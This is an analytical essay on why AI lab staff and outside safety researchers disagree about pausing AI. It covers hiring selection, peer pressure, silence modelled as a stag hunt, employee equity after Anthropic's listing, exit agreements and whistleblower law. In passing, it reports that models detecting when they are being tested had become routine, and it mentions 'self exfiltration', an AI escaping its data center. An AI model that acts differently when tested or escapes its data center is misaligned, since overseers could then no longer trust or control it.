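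The third stage came in the three months after the resignation. Zarkesh had hundreds of conversations with employees of other labs, safety researchers and journalists, and was surprised by how much further they shifted Zarkesh's views. Zarkesh now thinks that Anthropic has accelerated the race considerably and that its distrust of rivals and of China has made cooperation harder. In the letter, Zarkesh still credits the company for its safety research and for sacrifices such as delaying a major training run, and asks labs to agree on a way to pace AI development, which is much less than a ban.

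So Zarkesh's departure was partly selection, since it separated a doubter from the believers who stayed. But the doubts had formed inside the company, and some of the difference between Zarkesh and those former colleagues arose only after Zarkesh left. That later shift may not have made Zarkesh's views more accurate. Zarkesh credits the distance from Anthropic with exposing motivated reasoning, but people who have quit a job also have a motive to believe they were right to quit.

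Coxon's earlier views are harder to establish because his resignation thread doesn't describe what he believed when he entered the industry three years before. He had been at Anthropic for four months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and left two months before any of his shares would have vested. He resigned over the combination of competitive pressure and models that were becoming harder to monitor. He said that models detecting when they were being tested had become an everyday part of the work.

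He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but he worried that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He therefore resigned more over what he expected Anthropic to do than over anything it had done, and colleagues who saw the same events could reasonably expect something different and stay.

Coxon's policy views were milder than the tone of his resignation might suggest. He was optimistic about coordination, and thought the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face had made agreements between American labs more feasible. He added that preventing a global race "may require costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". His position is somewhere between Zarkesh's and that of people who want a ban now.

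When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he said he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time it built AGI. He could have lost that confidence without coming to see AI itself as more dangerous, so his current estimate of a 70 percent chance of catastrophe isn't by itself evidence that his time at OpenAI changed his view of the risk.

All three leavers came to doubt that the companies would act responsibly under pressure. Carlsmith was more comfortable joining Anthropic than he would have been joining some of its competitors, because he thought its attitude to safety was better. These cases are too few to be sure, but trust in a particular company may affect where people work more than fear of AI does.

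### Telling selection from persuasion

A better test would follow the same people for several years. Suppose the lab in the worked example surveyed its staff when it hired them and again after the departures, and found that support for a ban had fallen from 25 to 16 percent. Departures alone would have reduced it to 21 percent. The rest of the drop could come from 14 of the remaining 70 supporters changing their minds. Two anonymous surveys would show only the total drop, and someone unaware of the departures might conclude that the lab had persuaded twice as many people to change their minds as it had.

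New recruits can also change a lab's overall support for a ban. If the lab doubled by hiring 340 more people, and 10 percent of them favored a ban, support would fall from 21 to 15 percent without anyone leaving or changing their mind. At fast-growing companies, hiring could easily hide changes in the views of existing staff.

Carlsmith's case shows that an advocate of restraint can join a lab, and Zarkesh's shows that an employee can lose faith in a lab while working there and lose more after leaving. But individual histories don't show how often such things happen, so we can't tell from them whether 5 or 50 percent of lab staff ever change their minds.

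### Why public leavers are unusual

Most people who change jobs don't publish their reasons. People who resign in protest are more likely to, because they have a warning to give and an audience for it. Someone who leaves a lab to start a company or look after a parent has no such warning, and few strangers would read their explanation.

People who leave AI labs don't always expect public attention. Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team since its formation, posted his resignation letter online. Landymore reports in *Doom and Gloom* that Sharma warned in the letter of a world "in peril" but gave almost no specifics. Sharma wrote in *Why I Left Anthropic* that he had only wanted to say an honest goodbye before a quiet period, and that invitations from podcasts and news programs surprised him. The public hears most about the departures that journalists find most dramatic,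 even when the person leaving wasn't trying to start a campaign.

People who announce that they are joining a lab are unusual too. Carlsmith explained his decision partly because he was already known for writing about AI risk and didn't want readers to take his new job as an endorsement of everything Anthropic did. A new employee with no public record doesn't have a similar reason to explain the move.

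In the worked example, half of the 60 people who left the lab favored a ban. If six of those 30 supporters published their reasons, and only one of the other 30 did, six of the seven public accounts would come from ban supporters. A reader would conclude that nearly everyone who leaves a lab favors a ban. The reader would also hear nothing from the 400 ban supporters who never took a lab job, although they outnumber the supporters who left by 13 to one and account for most of the gap.

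## Do colleagues change what people believe or what they say?

Lab employees could come to express similar views even if the labs had hired at random, because colleagues can influence both what a person believes and what they are willing to say. The second effect, called preference falsification, does not change the person's private opinion.

It is hard for outsiders to tell whether lab staff have changed their minds or are keeping quiet. Suppose 40 percent of a lab's recruits favor a ban when they arrive, 30 percent still do two years later, and 10 percent say so in public (these numbers are made up). Outsiders see only the 10 percent who speak publicly. An anonymous survey after two years would also find the 20 percent who favor a ban but keep quiet, but not the 10 percent who changed their minds. The quiet supporters could speak up as soon as it became safe, while those who changed their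 minds would need new reasons to favor a ban again.

Colleagues pass on evidence as well as prejudice, so there can be good reasons to change your mind at work. But people don't weigh the evidence on every question. In an online discussion of jobs at OpenAI, one participant imagined researchers who think hard about technical problems but absorb their political opinions from the people they eat lunch with. If many capabilities staff are like that, opinion within a lab about a pause could depend on a few talkative people. Nobody seems to have measured how common such researchers are.

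### Interviews with 25 researchers

The most detailed evidence about workplace culture comes from interviews that Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) conducted in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They asked researchers about AI systems that could do AI research themselves, and about an "intelligence explosion", in which each AI designs a better one, faster each time, until the process no longer needs people.

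The team invited 182 researchers, and 25 (about 14 percent) agreed to take part. Seven came from a search for papers on the subject and eight from workshops at two large machine-learning conferences. The other ten came through professional contacts and earlier participants, whom the team asked to suggest people who might disagree with them. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes, and the team kept participants anonymous.

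| Affiliation | Participants |
|---|---|
| Leading lab | 7 |
| Formerly at a leading lab | 4 |
| University | 9 |
| Other company | 3 |
| Nonprofit | 2 |

Twenty of the 25 researchers named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself. They disagreed more about how it would happen. Lab researchers mostly saw a fairly clear path, in which models get better at coding and then at research. Academics were more divided. Several expected obstacles that would require a conceptual breakthrough, and one PhD student doubted that language models could come up with ideas that change the direction of a field. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of PhD students.

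Participants also said that colleagues at similar institutions tended to think as they did. Social influence would produce that pattern, but so would the selection of like-minded people or evidence that only one group had seen.

The question closest to a conditional pause was about red lines, limits that should trigger "a big response by AI developers or governments" if AI crosses them. Participants were split, and the skeptics included people inside and outside the labs. One lab researcher thought verifying everyone's compliance would be "a nightmare". Another expected today's thresholds to look "pretty silly" in hindsight. A forecaster at a nonprofit argued that the more concrete a red line is, the less closely it tracks the danger it is meant to capture. Another nonprofit researcher preferred mandatory reporting and monitoring to hard limits.

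Because the answers were anonymous, the lab researchers who doubted red lines probably meant what they said. Both nonprofit researchers also had doubts, so these evidently aren't limited to lab staff. This is modest evidence that the disagreement is reasoned, though two people are too few to represent outside safety researchers.

### Where people can talk about risk

All the lab participants had thought about self-improving AI and said they discussed it regularly at work. One was impressed that the company's leaders "are aware of these worries and talk openly about them". Another said management encouraged such conversations even among people who didn't believe in AGI, but that academics avoided the subject for fear of losing funding.

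That last claim was secondhand, but academics gave similar accounts of their own workplaces. One PhD student said that anyone who raised the idea of an intelligence explosion risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A professor said skepticism is part of academic culture, where people who don't criticize seem not to know enough. Field and colleagues attribute this partly to decades of broken promises about AI and partly to peer review, which rewards criticism. Attitudes may also vary by country. A professor from China who raised the idea on Weibo found that people there didn't think it was possible.

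In 2025, then, it was apparently easier to talk about the most extreme risks at a lab than at a university. But calling for a halt is different from talking about risk, because an employee who argues that the company should stop is asking everyone in the room to give up their work. Executives can discuss how powerful their product might become without having to do anything about it. The interviewers asked whether colleagues talked about self-improving AI and whether they were worried, but not whether anyone could comfortably argue for shutting the lab down.

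The study has other limits. The academics had mostly written about AI systems that help with research and were not necessarily safety researchers, so the split between labs and universities is not the same as the split between lab staff and outside safety researchers over a pause. The sample wasn't random and may have missed the people most afraid to talk. Field alone identified the themes in the transcripts, and the team used Claude, an AI lab's product, to sort participants' positions for the charts.

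### Peer pressure or experience?

Lab staff may think alike because they have watched the same events. A former lab researcher told Field and colleagues that people inside the labs remember what AI was like two and four years ago, and all the objections that "just turned out to be false". A current lab researcher thought academics were less informed than many politicians.

Their difference in experience is a serious alternative explanation to peer pressure, and AI's rapid progress since the interviews has so far favored the lab researchers' view. That difference may also grow. Twenty participants clearly addressed whether labs would release models that can do AI research. Half expected labs to keep such models for internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release. If labs do keep them internal, insiders will increasingly rely on evidence that outsiders can't check.

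Academic skeptics also rely on experience, but theirs goes back further, and they remember decades in which AI failed to do what its promoters promised. Each group may be generalizing sensibly from the part of the record it knows best.

Experience of rapid progress can explain why lab staff take self-improving AI seriously, but not why they would oppose a pause. Someone who discovers that AI is improving faster than outsiders realize has, if anything, more reason to want extra time. The staff's willingness to keep building self-improving AI must come from something else, such as a belief that rivals would carry on or that their own company is the most careful.

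Former employees offer a rough test of whether colleagues influence beliefs. They saw what their colleagues saw until they left, but no longer work with them. If experience alone shaped beliefs, former employees should still see a clear path to automated research. The four who were interviewed had mixed views, which may mean that their old colleagues' influence had faded. But they may also have left because they already disagreed, or have missed the latest evidence.

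Outside evaluators with access similar to that of employees would be a better test, because they would see the same models but work for someone else. If they came to share lab staff's forecasts but still wanted a pause, experience with the models would be a poor explanation for why lab staff oppose one.

### What speaking up costs at a lab

People who have worked at labs give very different accounts of the consequences of disagreeing. In the September 2025 LessWrong thread about whether safety researchers should take a public stance, Richard Ngo recalled "a vague miasma of fear around talking publicly while at OpenAI". Ngo had felt this less at DeepMind and, looking back, often couldn't find anything concrete worth fearing. For a while Ngo hardly cared about staying at OpenAI, but was still scared of making people angry enough to be fired.

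Ngo's account helps separate fear from concerns about pay or careers. Someone who doesn't mind leaving a job has little to lose by being fired, so the fear was presumably of the anger itself. The account also suggests that staff could stay quiet even if a company dropped every rule against speaking out.

Samuel Buteau, who co-wrote the post that began the thread, described a friend at a lab who wouldn't publicly support an international agreement to end the race. The friend said Buteau didn't understand "how much face I'd lose with my colleagues". The friend accepted Buteau's argument that asking for limits on every company is loyal, but said colleagues would react badly anyway, and worried about being fired. This is weaker evidence than Ngo's account, because Buteau condensed many private conversations into one dialogue and was arguing a case.

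The Anthropic capabilities employee who favored a long moratorium said they regularly told colleagues so and did not find it "particularly socially costly", though they wouldn't expect the same at other labs. An OpenAI employee who opposed a ban defended Leo Gao's right to criticize the race and said labs needed a culture in which people felt free to do so.

Neel Nanda was less worried about being fired than about what senior people at the lab would think of safety researchers as a group. If a few caused a public-relations problem, executives might see all of them as "radical troublemakers" and stop listening. One person's statement could therefore reduce other safety researchers' influence, which would give even sympathetic colleagues a reason to discourage it. Nanda thought that an internal memo or a comment in a company-wide chat would have much the same benefits with less risk.

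Nanda also advised people to assume that anyone speaking to a large audience on behalf of a big company isn't fully speaking their mind. Nanda regretted that listeners might draw some wrong conclusions from Nanda's own podcast interviews, but considered it a cost worth paying. This is close to a firsthand admission of preference falsification, although leaving something out is milder than saying something you don't believe. (Companies also control who may speak to the press, which is a matter of formal rules more than of colleagues' opinions.)

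The accounts are easier to reconcile if the consequences of speaking openly depend on the lab and the audience. The Anthropic employee described remarks to colleagues, Ngo described public statements, and they worked at different companies. The thread is a biased source, because the people with the most to fear would not have posted in it. Former employees can speak more freely, but may remember a workplace they left as worse than it was.

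All these accounts date from 2025, and some candid views have become easier to express since then. After Coxon resigned, Hubinger wrote that he and others at Anthropic did worry that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Pigman (2026) reported in *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* that the company itself thought a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing", so an Anthropic employee who says so now is repeating the company's position. It may still be much harder for an employee to say that Anthropic should stop regardless of what its rivals do.

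### How people who agree can stay silent

Silence can last even when everyone privately wants to speak. The stag hunt, the game that helps explain why a careful lab might keep racing, also applies to its employees. Suppose Ana and Ben both want to call publicly for a halt. With the payoffs that Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, gives to the hunters, Ana would get:

| | Ben speaks | Ben stays silent |
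|---|---|---|
| Ana speaks | 4 | 0 |
| Ana stays silent | 3 | 3 |

If they speak together, people listen. If Ana speaks alone, she annoys her colleagues and changes nothing. Let $p$ be the probability that Ben speaks. Speaking is then worth $4p$ to Ana on average and silence is always worth 3, so she should speak only if

$$4p > 3, \quad \text{or} \quad p > 0.75$$

If she thinks there is an even chance that Ben will speak, she can expect only 2 from speaking, so she stays quiet. Ben reasons the same way, and both get 3 when they could have had 4.

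Larger groups find this harder if everyone has to take part. Soares thought that 12 respected people at one lab could change what their colleagues were willing to consider. Suppose the statement works only if all 12 make it, and each of the other 11 decides independently with probability $q$. Ana should speak only if

$$q^{11} > 0.75, \quad \text{or} \quad q > 0.974$$

If all 11 of her colleagues had to sign, she would need to be more than 97 percent sure of each one. If any five were enough, she would need to be only about 51 percent sure of each. A statement that takes effect once a modest number of people have signed is therefore much easier to organize than one that needs everyone to sign.

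Ben will speak only if he expects Ana to. To count on him, Ana has to know that he agrees with her, that he knows her opinion, that he knows she knows his, and so on. This is called common knowledge. In *Why Authoritarians Fear Common Knowledge*, Pinker quotes a Soviet-era saying in which the people know their rulers are lying, the rulers know that they know, and the people know that too, yet the lying continues. Pinker suggests that even these three levels of knowledge may have been too few for people to challenge the lies together.

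People often misjudge what others think. *Power Lies Trembling* (Ngo, 2025) draws on Timur Kuran's book about preference falsification, which cites a 1970s study where only 18 percent of white Americans favored racial segregation, but as many as 47 percent believed that most did. When people discover such a mistake, public opinion can change very quickly, which Kuran calls a preference cascade.

In a simple threshold model, one person can determine whether a whole group speaks out. Suppose ten employees would each call for a halt once enough others had. The first needs nobody, the second needs one other, the third needs two, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. The first speaks, the second follows, and eventually all ten have spoken. But if the second employee needs two others instead of one, the first speaks and nobody follows. An outsider would see ten employees calling for a halt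 in the first case and only one in the second, although the employees' opinions were almost identical in both.

This model ignores the fact that some people have more influence than others. In one of Skyrms's examples, a central figure deals with everyone in the group. If that person starts hunting stag, everyone else will probably do the same within two rounds, and if that person stops, the others will probably stop as quickly. A statement from a lab's chief scientist might therefore have more effect than statements from a dozen junior researchers.

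Resignations might also make it easier for the next person to speak up. Fortune (2026) commented that Coxon had given other researchers an opening to voice their discomfort. It added that because Coxon had shared few details, others might feel less pressure to prove their case.

These models show how silence could hide agreement at the labs, but they don't show that it does. As Ngo points out, threshold models allow only for support and opposition, while most people are noncommittal about most things. The stag hunt also assumes that Ana wants a halt. If she thought a joint call for one would do more harm than good, it might be worth 2 to her instead of 4, and she would stay silent whatever Ben did. Nanda has stated a similar position. An outsider can't tell whether a silent employee objects to a joint call or would join one if colleagues did.

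### A pledge that waits for others

In May 2026 a LessWrong post proposed a way for worried lab researchers to act without going first. Each would pledge to stop advancing AI capabilities for some number of months, and the pledge would take effect only if enough researchers across the leading labs signed it. Signers could then take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research.

The idea came partly from biologists who had agreed to halt work on mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of life's normal molecules. Researchers would first be surveyed on what conditions they would accept. A website would then publish the number of pledges at each company, identifying companies only by letter, so that researchers could see how many others were willing without learning who they were.

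In terms of the stag hunt, the pledge removes the worst outcome, which is speaking alone. Say that a pledge that takes effect is worth 4 to the signer, and one that never does is worth $3 - c$, where $c$ is the cost of the risk that the signer's name leaks. If $p$ is the probability that enough others sign, pledging is worthwhile when

$$4p + (3 - c)(1 - p) > 3, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{c}{1 + c}$$

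If the cost $c$ is 0.1, the required probability falls from 75 percent to about 9 percent. But if a leak were as likely and as damaging as speaking alone, $c$ would be 3 and the required probability would be 75 percent again. The scheme therefore depends on secrecy, and the author knew of no risk-free way to check that pledgers worked at a lab.

A walkout could also be worth much less than 4 to the people taking part, because they might lose their pay or their jobs. In the United States, a foreign researcher on an H-1B work visa who was fired would have 60 days to find a new sponsor, and researchers at the Chinese companies on the author's list might face penalties beyond losing a job. Knowing that others would walk out wouldn't help someone who couldn't accept these risks.

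One commenter estimated that less trustworthy labs were two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long halt would need researchers from companies such as xAI to join. The author didn't have the capacity to run the project and offered it to anyone who did. If someone ran it, a low count would show that few people were willing to walk out, but it wouldn't show how many wanted a halt.

### Pressure among outsiders

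Outside safety researchers face some of the same pressures from their own colleagues. In 2023 the forecaster Nuño Sempere argued that people in the community worried about AI hear a filtered set of arguments. A small group of intelligent people had spent years developing the case that AI is dangerous, but no comparable group had developed the opposing case, because people who found the idea implausible usually lost interest. A skeptical newcomer could therefore lose every debate with a committed believer even if a full search for arguments would have favored the skeptic.

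A community can shift its members' beliefs without anyone lying. Suppose there are ten good arguments on each side, and the community has found eight for alarm and two against. A fair-minded person who hears those ten will probably become alarmed. Sempere also noticed that people who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area tended to raise their estimates of the risk, and suspected that leaders there treated alarming conclusions as a sign of being rational. Sempere still took the danger seriously, having put the chance of catastrophe at about 10 percent.

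One person replied that social pressure mostly works against concern about AI, because the idea of AI killing everyone sounds like science fiction to most people. They also thought that unequal effort mattered less after years of debate, since the thousandth argument adds less than the tenth. The first point is right about society as a whole, but someone whose friends and colleagues all worry about AI may care more about their opinion than the public's.

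Another reader, who worked at the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, reached an estimate of about 5 percent partly by deferring to more worried experts and then discounting their numbers. This reader saw that the habit could reward experts for exaggerating. Deferring also makes agreement less informative, because ten people who all take their estimates from the same two experts provide closer to two independent opinions than ten.

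These social pressures probably don't explain much of the difference between outsiders and lab safety staff, because the two groups read the same forums and often have the same friends. Any effect should have raised both groups' estimates of the risk. The pressures could help explain why some outsiders put the risk at 70 percent or more, if people with alarmed peers keep raising their estimates. But people who already held such views may also have sought out others who shared them.

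Jan Kulveit, who objected to the memos at the February 2026 summit of safety leaders, described the result as an echo chamber. The memos were about people using AI to seize power. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more resources for that problem, though many may have answered before reading the memos. Comparing early answers with late ones would help show whether the memos changed anyone's mind.

Outsiders may also hide their opinions. In 2023 Leahy and Gabe accused people at safety organizations and funders of privately wanting AI progress to stop while publicly backing milder policies. They called this lying and said it made things harder for those who openly asked for a halt, because people kept telling them they were in the minority. If Leahy and Gabe were right, outsiders' public statements then understated support for stopping, as employees' silence may now.

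One commenter replied that supporting a second-best policy isn't dishonest, just as someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass. Another asked whether most of the accused believed that progress should stop, and warned that people might start to treat sincere disagreement as dishonesty. Leahy and Gabe wrote that they had heard such views in many private conversations, but nobody else can check how typical those conversations were.

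Outsiders also sometimes feel pressure to sound less worried. A commenter on *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* recalled worrying that giving honest probabilities in a 2020 survey of researchers would make the community look weird. The commenter gave them anyway, and thought the survey was anonymous.

By 2025 some outsiders were openly trying to put social pressure on lab employees who stayed silent. One reader described Bagiński and Buteau's call to distrust these employees as a threat. Buteau compared this distrust to how people at a conference treat someone who takes all the pizza, who gets dirty looks and a bad reputation but no threats. But dirty looks are still a social penalty, and readers of the thread seem to have already been imposing a mild one. Gao's criticism of the race drew many upvotes and thanks, while Nanda's refusal to call for a ban drew enough disagreement votes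 to puzzle another commenter.

Another participant predicted that if speaking out became the norm, people would feel pressure to say things more extreme than they believe. Some lab employees might then call for a ban mainly to avoid losing friends outside the labs, and policymakers would learn less from their statements.

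## What do pay, careers and company rules reward?

An employer controls its employees' shares, promotions and permission to speak to journalists, and a donor can decide whether an outside researcher has a job next year. Employers and donors can therefore discourage people from holding or voicing some views.

Such incentives can affect what people believe, say or do. An engineer with valuable shares might come to find the arguments against a pause convincing, keep quiet about wanting one, or continue training models while saying that the labs should stop. If the shares became worthless, the engineer might speak differently the next day. A sincere belief would probably take longer to change, because the engineer would still remember the arguments for it.

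### What lab employees own

Labs pay their staff partly in equity. A stock option lets an employee buy a share later at a fixed price, and a restricted stock unit becomes a share once the employee has stayed for an agreed time. Until then the award is unvested, and someone who quits or loses the job normally forfeits it.

Anthropic's awards are unusually well documented because the company listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange on November 19, 2026, at $83 a share. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026), employees' options and stock units covered about 2.8 billion shares. At the listing price, they were worth an average of about $43.9 million before tax for each of the company's roughly 5,300 employees. The options cost an average of $2.91 a share to exercise (Cameron, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record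 IPO*, 2026), so nearly all of their value is profit.

Early recruits raise that average. Cameron cites estimates that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million and 600 held more than $100 million, so the median employee probably had closer to $10 million than $44 million. Employees of Google DeepMind and Meta own shares in companies that make most of their money from advertising, so a pause would probably cost them proportionally less.

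### What a pause would cost an employee

Anthropic's shares closed at $88.30 on November 20, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). At that price, an employee's 40,000 unvested shares would be worth about $3.5 million. The employee would lose about $1.8 million of that if a pause halved the share price, and all of it if they lost their job.

But one employee's support barely changes whether a pause happens. Say that a public statement raises the probability of a pause by one in 100,000 and carries a 1 percent risk of dismissal. The expected loss in dollars is

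$$0.00001 \times 1{,}766{,}000 + 0.01 \times 3{,}532{,}000 \approx 18 + 35{,}320$$

This employee therefore has almost no reason to keep quiet to protect the share price, but even a small risk of dismissal is a substantial reason to do so. A chief executive's expected loss on shares is much larger. A founder with $10 billion in shares who could raise the probability of a pause by 5 percentage points would expect to lose $250 million by trying.

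The shares could still affect the employee's beliefs. Thinking that a pause is urgently needed could make every working day uncomfortable. Being wrong about a pause has almost no consequences for the employee, since one person's opinion won't decide the matter, so little stops them from settling on the more comfortable view.

Whether a pause would halve a lab's value depends on which other labs pause. If one lab stopped alone, its customers would drift to rivals with better models. If all of them stopped, each could keep selling its existing models and save the cost of training new ones, so shareholders might lose much less. Equity should therefore make employees less supportive of a unilateral pause than of a coordinated one. But employees who worry that a reckless rival would take the lead would have the same preference, so the preference alone doesn't distinguish the two explanations.

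Equity can also free people to speak once they have sold it. An employee with $5 million in the bank and $5 million in unvested shares would lose half their wealth if they lost their job. A newer colleague with the same unvested shares and $200,000 in the bank would lose 96 percent.

Anthropic's listing offers a rough test of whether equity keeps people quiet. MarketWatch reports that current and former employees, along with some other insiders, could sell up to 315 million shares at the start. More shares can be sold in stages over about a year from December 15, 2026. If equity does keep people quiet, some of them should become more outspoken as they sell. The result will be hard to interpret, because AI will also change during that year and some people will leave. On the day of the listing, Palazzolo asked in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* whether newly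 rich staff would stay.

### Why a lab might fear its own staff

Employees might be able to prevent a pause if hundreds of them objected together. After OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, most of the company's staff threatened to move to Microsoft, and he returned within days. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, an essay written after these events, suggests that a sudden pause could provoke a backlash on a similar scale. It argues that employees' likely reaction gives labs a strong reason never to pause.

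If one lab paused by itself in response to a prearranged danger sign, the pause would most affect the people who train the largest models, who would suddenly have little to do and might lose their jobs. They tend to have high status and long service, so they could rally their colleagues against the pause. They also know the lab's methods, so rivals would want to hire them. If they left, the lab would fall behind and its rivals would reach dangerous capabilities sooner, which the pause was meant to prevent. Leaders who foresaw this would be slow to conclude that the danger sign had appeared.

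The essay proposes several remedies. A lab could warn its staff early, perhaps by running an internal prediction market on whether a pause will begin within a year, and keep an up-to-date plan for reassigning them. Unhappy employees could take paid leave, for years if necessary. Leaders could build a culture in which people admire small sacrifices for safety, and labs could commit to pausing together. In the comments, readers suggested giving every employee a "pause role", a safety project to join if a pause began. They also wanted labs to pay in cash, or to buy back shares, so that employees wouldn't lose a lot of money when capabilities work stopped.

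Paying 500 people $1 million a year each to stay at home would cost $500 million a year, far less than compensating Anthropic's employees for a halved share price. That would cost about $116 billion, well above the $81.3 billion that Cameron says the listing raised. The listing partly replaces a buyback, since employees can now sell vested shares to other investors as the restrictions lift, but their unvested awards would still lose value if the company paused.

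Anthropic's directors have some legal room to accept such a loss. The company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI", according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). But the people who would have to carry out the pause would still lose just as much.

One reader thought the reassignment problem was easier than it looked, because software companies reorganize large teams fairly often and the people who maintain servers don't much mind what runs on them. Another doubted that the remedies would gain much time, because newcomers would learn the scarce skills and AI might eventually replace human researchers.

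That last objection looks stronger now. By June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems, according to a company report quoted in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. A walkout would do less damage to a lab that depends less on its engineers, but its rivals could also continue developing AI with fewer people.

### How a company can do what its employees oppose

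A post on LessWrong argued that a company might risk destroying the world even if all its employees would rather it didn't. Suppose the company can either deploy an AI that has a 2 percent chance of destroying the world or hold it back and run a 3 percent risk of bankruptcy (these numbers are made up). A company that cared only about money would deploy the AI, because either disaster would leave it with nothing and bankruptcy is the more likely one.

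The post listed several ways the company could prevent or overcome employees' objections. High pay will persuade some people to go along. Managers can hire people who doubt the danger or are shy about objecting. They can dismiss objectors one at a time, so that each expects to lose their job without changing the decision. They can also limit knowledge of the risk to a small team that rarely talks to anyone else.

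These mechanisms can operate without anyone planning them. For instance, if a risk team never gets enough money, its members may leave without being pushed out. The post offered these mechanisms as possibilities and did not claim that they were the main forces in real labs.

An OpenAI employee replied that selective hiring was "very real", since many people who fear extinction from AI refuse to join the company. The employee said most worried staff who left had felt sidelined or unhappy. The employee knew of only one person whom OpenAI had arguably fired for acting on such fears, and said the circumstances were complicated.

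A reader asked whether a taboo kept colleagues from arguing about the danger. The employee thought no taboo was needed to keep them quiet, because most people see their work as just a job and care more about money, pleasant coworkers and their families than about where the technology is going. OpenAI had also roughly doubled in size every year, and recruits from Google or Amazon brought their old companies' cultures with them.

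If this is accurate, many capabilities staff may have no strong opinion about a pause. Pay would then get them to do the work but have little effect on what they believe or say.

Another commenter worried that people at many labs think their own company would use its power better than whoever replaced it. Some of them may be right, but they can't all be, because only one lab can be the most responsible.

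Arguments about hidden mechanisms are hard to refute. If someone looked for biased hiring at a lab and found none, a critic could always suppose that the bias works through something vaguer, such as "culture fit". One participant in the discussion raised this problem and compared it to how hard it is to prove or disprove hiring discrimination.

### Who may speak to journalists

Company rules can restrict speech without affecting anyone's pay. In the 2025 LessWrong thread about public stances, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said that large companies in general probably let employees appear on podcasts or talk to reporters on the record only while they trust them not to cause an embarrassing headline. Communications departments often insist on the right to edit a podcast, and hosts have a reason to agree because they want to interview other employees later. Researchers can get some alarming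 ideas past these controls by using jargon, such as "self exfiltration" for an AI escaping from its data center.

Nanda expected that an employee who called the AI race insane in interviews would probably lose permission to give them. Nanda thought that repeatedly appearing on prominent podcasts against instructions might be grounds for dismissal, but wasn't confident even of that, and considered a provocative social media post much less serious.

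Nate Soares imagined a lab researcher mentioning in passing, before a technical conversation, that the situation was ridiculous and that it would be better to stop. If the lab then barred the researcher from giving interviews, Soares thought, it was misleading the public and using its alignment researchers to make the AI race look respectable. He argued that those researchers could probably do more good elsewhere. He suggested that anyone warned about such a remark should contest the warning, since the company might back down.

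Nanda replied that press officers' caution is weak evidence about a company's technical decisions, and that only a small fraction of safety staff give interviews.

That may be a fair defense of working at the lab, but the policy would still distort what outsiders hear. Suppose 40 of a lab's 100 safety researchers want a halt, and the lab lets only its ten most discreet give interviews. The public could then hear no calls for a halt, even though nobody had changed their mind or lied.

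### Exit agreements and whistleblower law

In May 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees had to promise never to criticize the company or risk losing shares that had already vested. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, though he expected this to cost him about 85 percent of his family's wealth. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and within days the company dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises. The agreements penalized only what people said, so they are an unusually clear example of an incentive that could silence people without changing their minds.

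On June 4, 2024, less than a month after the Vox report, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked labs to drop agreements that forbid criticism about risk and to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked labs to tolerate open criticism and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed.

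The letter's signers argued that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while much of what worried them was legal. The letter did not ask for a pause. Nanda was the only current lab employee to sign by name. The four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously, which suggests they still expected some penalty for speaking even after the company had withdrawn its exit terms.

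California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, fills part of the gap. It forbids developers of the most powerful models to retaliate against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public arising from a catastrophic risk. These employees may report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which excludes most capabilities staff. It does not give the same protection to employees who go to a newspaper.

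These protections do little for an employee who simply thinks that all the labs should stop. Such an opinion reveals no secret and reports no specific danger. (California also forbids employers to control their employees' political activities, which might help someone who campaigned for a ban outside work.)

### A poll of AI workers

Fear of professional consequences appears to be widespread among AI workers. In an October 2026 poll by Movchan Agency, a marketing firm, 82 percent of the AI workers polled said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky, as Mousicos reported in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (2026). Asked why, 42 percent cited fear of being blacklisted by the industry, and 40 percent cited fear of losing equity or vesting. Seventy-two percent said they would support a "memorandum" to pause AI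 capabilities, presumably meaning a moratorium.

The poll shows very little about labs. "AI workers" could include people who build customer-service chatbots for a bank, and the headline figures don't separate lab staff from everyone else. If lab staff made up 5 percent of respondents, the overall share who had kept quiet could be 82 percent whether all the lab staff had or none had. The share among other respondents would be 81 percent in the first case and 86 percent in the second.

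The question was also broad. It covered concerns about safety, capability or accuracy, so a person who heard an exaggerated sales pitch and didn't object would count as silent. Mousicos adds that nearly a quarter of respondents thought their company overstated what its AI could do. A marketing firm also has an incentive to publish a striking number. The 40 percent who mentioned equity are a reason to ask lab employees the same question, but that figure doesn't show how lab employees would answer.

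### What outsiders stand to lose

Outside safety researchers generally have less money at stake than lab staff, but their jobs can depend more directly on their beliefs. An Anthropic engineer who decides that AI is safe can keep working as before. If someone at a nonprofit devoted to preventing extinction reaches the same conclusion, they lose the reason for their job and may lose standing among friends in the field. That gives the nonprofit researcher a motive to keep believing the risk is high.

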